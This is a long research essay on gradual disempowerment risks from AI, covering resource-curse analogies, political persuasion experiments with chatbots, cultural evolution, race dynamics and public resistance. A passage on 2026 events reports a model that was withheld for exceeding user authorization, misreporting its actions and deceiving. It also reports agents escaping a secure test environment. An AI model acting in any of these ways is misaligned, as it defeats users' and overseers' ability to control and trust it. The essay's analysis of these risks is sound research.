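In some ways, AI looks less dangerous than oil. The countries that lead in AI include old, rich democracies, which seem to cope best with windfalls. Many of their citizens own shares through pension funds and would receive part of the profits. Unlike oil, AI could also help people organize or scrutinize their governments.

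The Gulf states fit poorly with the idea that people are protected because they are needed. Foreigners do most of the work in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, but have few rights. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, receive secure jobs and generous benefits. Rulers apparently have other reasons to keep citizens content, such as family ties, religion and the fear of unrest. These reasons could weaken, but they wouldn't disappear simply because AI did the work.

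### Verdicts and priority

| Claim | Verdict | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| AI will take over most paid work | Unchanged, because employment so far fits both outcomes | Employment falls in most occupations and age groups while output grows |
| People will then lose their income | Narrowed to people with little capital or public support | Wages fall for years and ownership of AI stays concentrated |
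| Governments that don't need people's taxes become less democratic | Narrowed to autocracies, and possibly to one region | An established democracy decays after most of its revenue stops coming from work |
| Such governments stop providing welfare | Narrowed to governments that also have little to fear from the public | Services decline even where people can still remove the government |
| States gave people schools and votes because they needed their work | Narrowed to people who could refuse to cooperate or rebel | New historical studies find that demand for labour predicts both better than unrest does |

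A chain like this is less certain than any of its steps. If each of the four steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain would have a 24 percent chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how someone could think every step likely and the outcome unlikely. A 24 percent chance of people permanently losing their influence would still justify a great deal of work.

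This warning has a stronger claim to priority than the warnings about stock markets because the harm could be permanent. It is less clear how much anyone can do about it. If the research on oil is a guide, institutions protect people best when they are in place before the money arrives, so effort now may do much more good than effort later. Another comparison of oil and democracy across countries would add little, since Ross thought by 2015 that researchers had perhaps already learned all they could from the usual data. It would be more useful to run experiments like the one in Indonesia in rich democracies, to test whether voters watch a government less closely when companies, rather than workers, fund it.

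A popular remedy is a public fund that saves AI profits for everyone, like Norway's oil fund, which holds more than 300,000 dollars per citizen. The weakness of this idea is that a government with a majority in parliament can rewrite the rules meant to restrain it, as happened in Guyana. The government there set up a fund in 2019 with strict limits on spending. Two years later a new government changed the law to spend more, and in 2024 it raised the limits again. These changes may well have been popular, since the extra money paid for free university places and a cash grant of 1,000 dollars. Swenson and Schmoll conclude that electoral reform and politicians' commitment to democracy matter more than the design of the fund.

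Proposals to give every citizen a share in AI companies have the same problem. Shares would replace some of the income people lose from work, and owners might get a vote on how the companies behave. But shares have value only while courts enforce owners' rights, and a government that no longer needed or feared its citizens could take them away. Reforms would address the danger more directly if they preserved people's ability to remove their government and kept a few people with AI from gaining control of the police and army.

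## Whether AI persuasion would undermine public judgement

The power to vote out a government protects people only if they can judge how well it has served them. Some people who warn about structural risk fear that AI will damage that judgement, and they make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that AI will change many people's views through personalised messages. The other is that AI will shape which ideas spread, because it will write, select and pass on much of what people read and hear.

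A chatbot might be very persuasive even if hardly anyone uses it, and AI might choose the news that everyone reads without arguing for anything. Persuasion isn't harmful in itself, since people often change their minds for good reasons. Public judgement suffers if AI misleads people, or if a few companies or politicians decide what everyone else hears.

### Campaigns that change few votes

Political scientists have good evidence that changing votes is hard. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on American campaigns with nine new ones. In most of these experiments, a real campaign contacted a random selection of voters and left similar voters alone. The best estimate of how contact affected which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. The 40 earlier experiments suggested that contact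 in the last two months before election day won over about one voter in 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

Contact did work under some conditions. Messages sent long before an election often changed people's preferences at first, but the effect faded before they voted. On ballot measures, where people vote on a policy, contact moved the vote by about 3 points on average. Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. Close to a general election, voters know which party they prefer and have already heard most of the arguments, so another leaflet or visit has little effect.

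Most of these experiments tested letters, phone calls and visits, and few tested online advertising. Kalla and Broockman also accept that campaigns might find more persuasive messages, which people expect AI to provide.

### Whether false stories are in short supply

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. AI makes false stories easier to produce, but they were already easy to produce and plentiful, and most people see very few of them. A small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of them. On this view, misinformation is limited by how many people want it and how much attention they have.

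They give similar answers to the fears that AI will make false stories more convincing or tailor them to each reader. Better fakes won't affect people who never see them, and honest journalists can use AI too. Because reliable news is so much more common, AI would have to improve the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it improved the appeal of reliable news for the harm to outweigh the benefit. Tailoring a message doesn't reduce the cost of getting it to the reader.

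In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), Simon and Altay reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the predicted large effects did not happen. That counts against the forecasts for that year, but AI has improved a lot since. The argument about supply and demand also relies mostly on evidence from rich democracies with competitive media. It considers AI only as a source of things to read, although a chatbot can also answer a reader's objections.

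### Experiments with conversational AI

AI is more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Averaged across versions, the AI moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would have moved them by an estimated 15.9 points. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

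Giving the AI information about the person it was talking to made it only slightly more persuasive, by less than half a point. The AI was most persuasive when it packed the conversation with factual claims, which also made it less accurate. When researchers told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product, since telling a model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive.

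Chatbots' effect on voters' choice of candidate varies by country. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The Spokesman-Review reported that chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims.

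The small American effects fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation, because few voters could have had much left to learn about Trump. People are easier to persuade on policies about which they have no firm opinion, and most AI experiments have used such policies.

The more recent *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants, who were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The table shows how far the conversations moved opinions on British policies, compared with a non-political chat.

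| Persuader | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. All of these exchanges were typed, and the advantage might also shrink in face-to-face conversation.

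Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive to participants, and their sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were wrong. If audiences can't filter out errors, the accuracy of persuasive AI depends mostly on the people who build and deploy it.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. So AI's influence lasted longer than people's, but little of the effect of one conversation remained.

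### Paid attention and ordinary life

These experiments measure how an AI affects people who engage with it, usually because a researcher is paying them to. In ordinary life, most people delete a campaign's message. The effect on everyone a campaign contacts also depends on how many reply and how long they stay persuaded.

votes gained = people messaged × share who converse × share persuaded × share who stay persuaded

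Campaigns have begun to supply real figures for the second term. Before Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court election, a company called Convos messaged more than a million voters for a group aligned with the Democrats, which led to more than 10,000 conversations with its AI (Deseret News, 2026). Another company told NPR that 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (Javaid, 2026, *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*). Both companies got about one conversation per hundred voters or texts.

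Suppose one in ten people who talk with an AI change their vote, and 40 percent of those still hold their new preference on election day.

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400 votes

That is one vote for every 2,500 people messaged, even though the AI persuaded a tenth of the people it talked to. That one-in-ten rate is invented and probably generous, because a shift of 10 points on an opinion scale doesn't mean a tenth of people switch sides. The people who reply may also already be supporters. Still, 400 votes could decide a close local election, and AI makes them cheap to pursue.

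Persuasion can also fail when people pay attention. Many of the voters in Kalla and Broockman's experiments had talked to a canvasser on their doorstep, and most still voted as they would have anyway. Even a chatbot that everyone listened to might therefore change few votes for president. It would probably have more influence over referendums, primaries and obscure policies, where voters can rely less on party labels.

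AI may also be better at getting supporters to act than at converting opponents. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested 14,779 British adults and found that a conversation of about seven minutes with an AI raised the proportion who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect was mostly among people who already agreed with the cause. The instructions that changed opinions most were the least effective at producing signatures, so studies of opinion may miss part of AI's political influence. The results may not extend to more demanding actions or to everyday settings, because signing a petition takes only a minute and the participants were paid for their attention.

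### The Russian and Iranian campaigns of 2026

Covert propaganda is a good field test of AI persuasion because propagandists have to find their own audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for and wrote much of its material themselves, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. But they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. An Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles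 under their names, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026). It also used AI to write many social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention.

OpenAI found that false stories in established news outlets reached more people than fake social media accounts did, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). This supports Simon, Altay and Mercier. AI made the fake accounts' comments almost free to produce, but it couldn't make anyone read them, whereas an editor who accepted an article gave it an audience. In May 2024, Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had already said of earlier campaigns that AI didn't solve the problem of distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

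The campaigns weren't harmless, though. OpenAI placed the Russian one in Category 5 of its impact scale, the first campaign it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). An official denial shows that a story spread, but not that it changed many minds. The operators' reports are also weak evidence of success, because operators have a reason to exaggerate to their superiors. And OpenAI can describe only campaigns that used its products and that it caught.

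### Ideas that no longer need people to spread

The claim about which ideas spread comes from Kulveit and colleagues, who treat culture as a kind of evolution in which recipes, customs and ideologies compete. Until now, these could survive only by passing from person to person. Kulveit and colleagues think this has protected people, because useful ideas tended to spread by helping the communities that adopted them, and an idea that ruined its community usually disappeared with it.

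AI can now write, choose and pass on ideas itself. An idea might therefore spread because AI systems handle it easily or because it holds people's attention, even if it harms them. AI could also try far more variations of a story or slogan than people can, which would leave societies less time to develop resistance. At the extreme, an ideology hostile to people could survive without human followers. In a milder version, human culture would flourish but matter less, which Kulveit and colleagues compare to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today.

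Their example of an idea that suits machines is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the articles ended up in the data used to train new models. Later models from other companies could take on the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that an idea can pass from one AI to another through public writing. But Sydney became famous because people found it entertaining, so its spread still depended on human interest.

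Research on cultural evolution gives mixed support to the rest of the argument. Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson estimated from records of warfare in New Guinea that competition between groups would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread a beneficial custom (*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, 1995). Kulveit and colleagues rely chiefly on Boyd and Richerson here. If the failure of whole communities removes bad ideas that slowly, it can't be what protects people from them now, and losing it would make little difference for centuries. Communities can also copy successful neighbours, which is faster, and AI could weaken that process sooner.

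There is also some evidence that AI favours the same ideas as people. Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield asked a language model to retell stories repeatedly, as in a game of Chinese whispers (*Large Language Models Show Human-Like Content Biases in Transmission Chain Experiments*, 2023). Like people in earlier experiments, the model tended to keep details that were negative, threatening or about social relationships. This makes AI seem less likely to create a culture alien to people, at least while models learn mainly from human writing. The quality of culture could still suffer, because AI could amplify the taste for scandal and danger that already distorts the news.

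### Why campaign experiments don't settle it

A campaign experiment compares voters who received a message with voters who didn't. Both groups follow the same news and choose between the same parties, so if AI changed the news or the parties' policies, the change would reach both groups and the comparison would show no effect. Kalla and Broockman say their results don't cover candidates' positions or media coverage. Whoever chose the headlines could still set the political agenda even if advertisements never changed a vote.

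Other research suggests that this kind of influence is real. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on agreed subjects in randomly chosen weeks (*How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, 2017). Over the week, stories from a few of these outlets increased nationwide Twitter posts about the broad subject by a total of about 63 percent of a normal day's volume.

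On the other hand, a large trial of social media feeds found little effect on opinions. Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced people's usual algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, 2023). Over three months around the 2020 American election, this changed what people saw but had no significant effect on how polarized they were. The trial has the same limitation as the campaign experiments, because politicians and journalists kept writing for the usual algorithm.

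A proper test would compare whole societies, which researchers can do on a small scale. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts randomly divided 14,341 visitors to a music website into separate groups. In most groups, people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different groups, although the best songs seldom did badly. Researchers could repeat this with an AI recommending songs, or political arguments, in some of the groups, to see whether it changed which ones became popular and whether people's own tastes still limited which ones could.

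### Companions and everyday advisers

The main obstacle to political messages is getting people's attention, which hardly applies to chatbots because people go to them for help or company. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier set aside the possibility that chatbots would form relationships with people and then mislead them, because it was entirely speculative. By 2025, Kulveit and colleagues could point to dedicated AI romantic partners and to a growing number of people who described an AI model as a close friend. There is still little evidence that anyone uses AI companions to mislead people about politics.

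Studies have found that people who use chatbots heavily tend to be lonelier. This is a correlation, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out chatbots. Heavy users also don't necessarily adopt a chatbot's views.

Politics is a small part of these conversations. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports a marketing company's estimate that people ask chatbots about 650,000 political questions a week, and says American strategists are already trying to influence the answers. The company sells advice on how brands appear in chatbots, so it has a reason to make the subject seem important. But an AI companion could affect someone's outlook without discussing an election. All the large persuasion experiments studied one or a few conversations, so nobody knows whether the effects of hundreds would accumulate or whether people would stop listening.

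The number of AI suppliers also matters. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, different AI models gave the same answer to open questions much more often than two people did, so a public that relied on a few models might hear a narrower range of ideas. False information in a shared source could mislead many people at once, as it misled the simulated AI traders. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign had equally good AI, the companies that supply it could decide which positions it would argue for. That power would be hard to see, because when a chatbot refuses to make an argument, there is no advertisement for anyone to complain about.

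### Separate verdicts on persuasion and on culture

Research supports only a narrow version of the claim that AI will change many people's views through targeted messages. AI persuades willing listeners better than skilled people do, at least in typed conversation. But targeting adds little, most of the effect fades within months, and few people choose to talk to a campaign's chatbot. The claim holds best for people without firm opinions, on questions without party labels. It would be stronger if a field experiment found that conversations with AI changed real votes close to a general election, or if the effects of repeated conversations built up. It would be narrower still if large campaigns used conversational AI for several elections and such experiments kept finding no effect.

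The claim that AI will shape which ideas spread is unchanged. Control over what people see can set a country's agenda, and many people now give AI their attention. But no study shows that AI selects ideas that are worse for people than the ones they would have chosen themselves. The claim would be stronger if groups that relied on AI recommendations came to favour ideas their members, on reflection, thought harmful. It would be narrower if people's own preferences still determined which ideas spread.

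This difference affects where extra effort should go. Several large teams already run persuasion experiments, and another paid survey of single conversations would add little. Field experiments with real campaigns would add more. Studies that follow the same people through months of conversation with an AI would also add more, and would help test both claims.

AI's influence on culture deserves a higher priority than the evidence for it would suggest, because few people have tested it and the harm might be hard to reverse, since a society that had lost the ability to notice bad ideas would also be bad at noticing that loss. But nobody has shown that a remedy would work. Javaid reports that some states, including California, make campaigns tell voters when they are texting with a machine. That respects voters' right to know, but labels on AI-written messages have not been found to make them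 less persuasive. Requiring AI companies to publish which political positions their models will and won't produce arguments for would address the companies' power more directly, and would let outsiders check whether the models behave as described.

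## Whether competition and public passivity make the outcome unavoidable

Trading pauses, tests for human reviewers and rules about what AI companies must publish can reduce these dangers only if somebody adopts them. A pessimist can reply that nobody will, and give two reasons why people may be unable to stop the danger even when they see it clearly.

1. Competition punishes restraint. A company, army or country that keeps people in control loses to rivals that don't.
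2. The public won't resist effectively, either because people don't object or because their objections change nothing.

If both premises held everywhere and forever, the outcome would be unavoidable and work to prevent it would be pointless. Kulveit and colleagues don't claim this. They answer "Not necessarily" to the question of whether people would notice their loss of influence and coordinate to stop it. But they also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and a reader could easily conclude that no such plan is possible.

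### How competition selects technologies

The idea that nobody can stop a useful technology is a form of technological determinism. Many sociologists and historians rejected determinism in the late twentieth century. When they studied how people developed bicycles or aeroplanes, they found inventors and users arguing over several possible designs. But researchers who compared whole societies over centuries kept finding trends that nobody seemed to have chosen, such as the growth in energy use. Allan Dafoe argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that both groups could be right, because choices that matter within one workshop or one decade may make little difference over much longer periods.

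Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. If one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, its rivals must adopt it too or risk losing land, customers and people. Eventually, most surviving societies use the technology, whether or not anyone likes living with it. Competition can have this effect even when wars and bankruptcies are rare, because leaders who foresee them copy their rivals in advance. Dafoe, who by then worked at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours that technology only opens a door and competition "forces us through".

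The main example is Japan. About four centuries ago, its rulers gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. The policy lasted roughly 200 years, though some historians doubt that Japan gave up guns completely, since many farmers kept them to drive off animals. Then in 1853 an American naval officer, Matthew Perry, arrived with steamships and cannon and demanded trade. Within about 15 years, a revolution brought in a government determined to learn all it could from Western industry.

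Japan held out for so long partly because it was an island. Competitive pressure therefore works only when rivals can reach each other, the technology gives a large advantage, and there is enough time. Dafoe adds that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, though the fear of falling behind an adversary still influences governments. Dafoe also looked specifically for a society that had defied this pressure and found an unusually clear case, so this example can't show how often societies give in to it.

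Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, examined two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They think leaders sped up adoption because they feared attack or coercion. *No True Scotland*, by the blogger criticalmaas, collects examples of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways, and argues that more paths are workable than people assume. Most of those societies had fewer rivals within reach than any country has today, so they are weaker evidence about AI.

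Dafoe's theory is hard to disprove, which is also a weakness of Perrow's theory of accidents. If a society does without a useful technology for fifty years, a determinist can always say that the competitive pressure hasn't arrived yet.

### An adoption game between two companies

Suppose two companies each decide whether to keep human review of their AI's decisions. Review is slow, so a company that drops it takes customers from one that keeps it. If both drop it, neither gains customers and both have more accidents. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions, with the first company's profit first.

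| | Second company keeps review | Second company drops review |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps review | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| First company drops review | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

The first company earns more by dropping review, whatever the second company does. It earns 8 instead of 6 if the second keeps review, and 3 instead of 2 if the second drops it. The second company is in the same position, so both drop review and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

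The result can change if the companies expect to go on competing. Suppose each keeps review as long as the other does, and drops it for good once the other does. After each year, the competition continues for another year with probability *p*.

total from keeping review = 6 + 6*p* + 6*p*² + … = 6/(1 − *p*)

total from dropping review = 8 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 8 + 3*p*/(1 − *p*)

Keeping review pays at least as well if 6 ≥ 8(1 − *p*) + 3*p*, which means that *p* must be at least 0.4.

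This assumes that each company finds out within a year what the other has done. If it takes *n* years, the company that cheats earns 8 in each of them, and the condition becomes *pⁿ* ≥ 0.4. So *p* must be at least 0.63 if the delay is two years, and at least 0.83 if it is five. Inspectors who find cheating sooner therefore make restraint easier to sustain, even if they have no power to punish.

A common rule can work even if the companies compete only once. Suppose a regulator fines any company that drops review. If the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught is more than 2 million, each company does better by keeping review, whatever the other does. A fine of 10 million would be enough if inspectors caught more than a fifth of offenders.

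Advanced AI could make restraint harder. If the first company to drop review won 20 million and put its rival out of business, *p* would have to be at least 0.7 for restraint to pay. Some people who fear a race expect a reward like this, because AI that speeds up research could turn a small lead into a permanent one.

The payoffs could also be more favourable. If accidents hurt the careless company most, it might earn only 5 by dropping review alone. Each company would then prefer to make the same choice about review that it expected the other to make. In that game, a widespread belief that the race is unstoppable could be self-fulfilling.

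### The security dilemma

States face similar choices. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how a state that arms itself for protection can make its neighbours feel less safe. They arm too, and all of them may end up in more danger, even if none of them wants a war. Jervis thought the danger was greatest when attack was easier than defence and nobody could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. When defence is easier and defensive weapons are recognisable, a state can protect itself without alarming anyone.

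This strengthens the first premise for military AI. An AI model that finds weaknesses in a country's own computers can also find them in an enemy's. A drone that a person steers may look identical to one that chooses its own targets, and a software update may turn one into the other, so an inspector who counted drones would learn little about whether people or software controlled them.

Jervis also explained how states can escape by increasing the benefits of cooperation, limiting the harm a cheat can do and making cheating easier to detect. Arms control gives some support to the last of these. The 1972 treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The 1993 treaty against chemical weapons created an inspectorate, and by July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared. Inspection is no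 guarantee, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Chemical weapons had also proved less useful in war than many governments once expected, and AI would probably be harder to give up.

### Conditions for restraint without a ruler

Elinor Ostrom, another political scientist, studied communities that share a resource each member is tempted to overuse. Many economists expected such a group to ruin the resource unless a government or private owner took charge. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes groups that had avoided this for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter.

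Ostrom found eight conditions that the long-lasting groups had in common. Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás compared these conditions with 91 later studies in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and found them well supported. For AI developers, the shared resource would be the safety that everyone gains if all developers hold back.

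| Ostrom's condition | Leading AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on who belongs to the group | Partly met: few companies can build the most advanced models, but Chinese rivals would be outside an American agreement |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Not met: no shared rule limits the pace of development |
| People whom the rules affect can help change them | Not met: the public has no seat in talks between companies |
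| Monitoring by people answerable to the group | Partly met: companies test their own models and publish some results |
| Penalties that start small and increase | Not met among the companies themselves |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Not met |
| Freedom from government interference in making rules | In doubt in the United States because of antitrust law |
| Local rules that fit within wider ones | Partly met: the EU has binding rules, but no worldwide agreement exists |

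None of the eight conditions is fully met, so Ostrom's work gives little reason to expect AI companies to restrain themselves as a group. But it gives no reason to think they never could, because the villages created most of these conditions themselves. Still, farmers who overgraze a pasture lose grass themselves and can change the rules the next year, whereas an AI company would suffer only a small part of the harm from a worldwide disaster, and there might be no chance to learn from it.

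### Restraint and rivalry in 2026

OpenAI held back a product on its own in September 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy but fell short on staying within what users had authorized and on telling them what it had done (Milwaukee Sun, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. Two days earlier, Fortune had reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents escaped from a secure test environment.

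These decisions are hard to reconcile with the claim that competition always defeats restraint. But OpenAI may have given up little by making them. Customers don't want a model that misreports its own work, so holding it back may have been good business. Jain described an especially high standard for models the company ships to users, which leaves open the possibility of riskier use inside the company. The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) records that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

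Joint restraint by AI companies has met a legal challenge. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to cooperate on slowing AI development, and the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. On 18 September subscribers to the four companies' chatbots sued them, alleging an illegal agreement that would reduce what customers get for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

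The subscribers cite a July statement in which senior staff at several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. This is useful evidence for the first premise because it comes from people who feel the pressure. But the statement also serves their interests, because blaming rivals lets a company avoid explaining its own choices.

Amodei had asked the American government for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that the work didn't have to wait for an exemption. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies. Hawley's worry is reasonable, because companies allowed to agree to slow down might also agree to keep prices high or shut out competitors. But while the law is unclear, companies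 have one more reason to act as if they were playing the game only once.

Governments made a little more progress on weapons. After 13 years of discussion, they agreed at a United Nations conference in Geneva on 21 November to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The players in this game have agreed to discuss a rule, but not inspections or penalties.

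### The charge that the scenarios leave out resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences disputes the second premise. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, because the feedback in their scenarios only reinforces change. Opposing feedback, like a thermostat, pushes back harder the further a change goes. Jedlička describes five social processes that could redirect the spread of AI.

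- **Interpretation.** People act on what they believe about a technology as well as on what it does. If enough customers believe a bank is failing, they withdraw their money and it fails. Likewise, if the public blames AI for layoffs, the political effect may be the same whether or not AI caused them.
- **Mobilisation.** People who share a grievance can form unions, parties and movements, which provoke opponents to organize too. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, in conflict with "anti-AI radicals" who have lost jobs or independence. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than textile workers were.
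- **Path dependence.** Early decisions become expensive to reverse. Parliament settled a dispute over the width of British railway tracks in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped the same width replace more than twenty others in the United States. Decisions about training data, or about whether to publish a model's weights, could have effects that last as long.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union has strong labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary measures. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and meet different responses in each.
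- **Attachment and reactance.** Some people may grow fond of AI companions and defend them. Others may feel that AI which advises and watches them is limiting their freedom. Psychologists use the word reactance for the urge to resist a perceived threat to one's freedom.

These processes could begin before AI becomes very powerful. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of superhuman AI, whether or not such AI ever arrives. Predicting disempowerment might then lead people to prevent it, which would make the prediction false.

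The charge against Kulveit and colleagues is partly fair, because they don't estimate how strong resistance would be. They do consider whether people could use the state and culture to protect their economic position, but argue that companies' growing influence would work against this. Jedlička acknowledges that they touch on revolution, but says they assume security forces with AI would hold it off.

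The strength of the resistance matters more than whether it exists. Suppose AI companies' political influence would grow by 10 percent a year without opposition. A backlash that lowers that growth rate by 5 percentage points only slows the growth, while one that lowers it by 15 makes their influence shrink. If the stronger backlash then weakens by one point each year because employers need fewer workers, the companies' influence shrinks for five years and then starts to grow. In that case, people could change the rules, but only for a limited time.

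Some of the five processes could also work against human control. Attachment could make people defend AI, and path dependence could make a bad decision hard to reverse. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt might strengthen the people it was meant to remove, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. The paper gives no way to tell when one process will outweigh another. It makes a good case that the future is less predictable than the scenarios suggest, but a weaker case that the future is safer.

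### How often movements succeed

The obvious reply to Jedlička is that people who fought machines usually lost. In 1811 and 1812, the Luddites, English textile workers, broke machinery that they blamed for lower wages and lost work. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the machines stayed in use.

Jedlička's other example, the Swing Riots, turned out differently. From 1830, farm labourers broke the threshing machines that had taken away much of their winter work. Courts hanged 19 of them and sent about 500 to Australia. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that threshing machines didn't return on the old scale for years. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (2015) that the riots also helped reformers win the election that led to the Great Reform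 Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote, though not the labourers.

Larger collections of cases also show a mixed record. William Gamson's *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) examined 53 American protest groups from 1800 to 1945 and found that about half won new advantages for the people they represented. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, most of them against governments or foreign occupiers. Fifty-three percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth later found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010.

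A success rate of one half is far from zero. But Chenoweth and Stephan explain the successes partly by large movements persuading workers, officials and soldiers to stop cooperating, and AI might eventually make that cooperation unnecessary. These studies are therefore strong evidence against the second premise today, but would be much weaker evidence against it if most people lost their leverage as workers.

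### The writers' strike, the school bans and the polls

The 2023 strike by American film and television writers supports both sides of this argument. About 11,500 writers stopped work for 148 days, partly over AI. They won a contract that barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or making writers use AI, but let writers use it if the studio agreed. The strike worked because studios couldn't yet make good scripts without writers. The writers used that leverage to get rules for later, a sensible strategy for anyone who expects to become easier to replace. But the contract lasted only three years, so they would have to defend those rules again with whatever leverage they had left.

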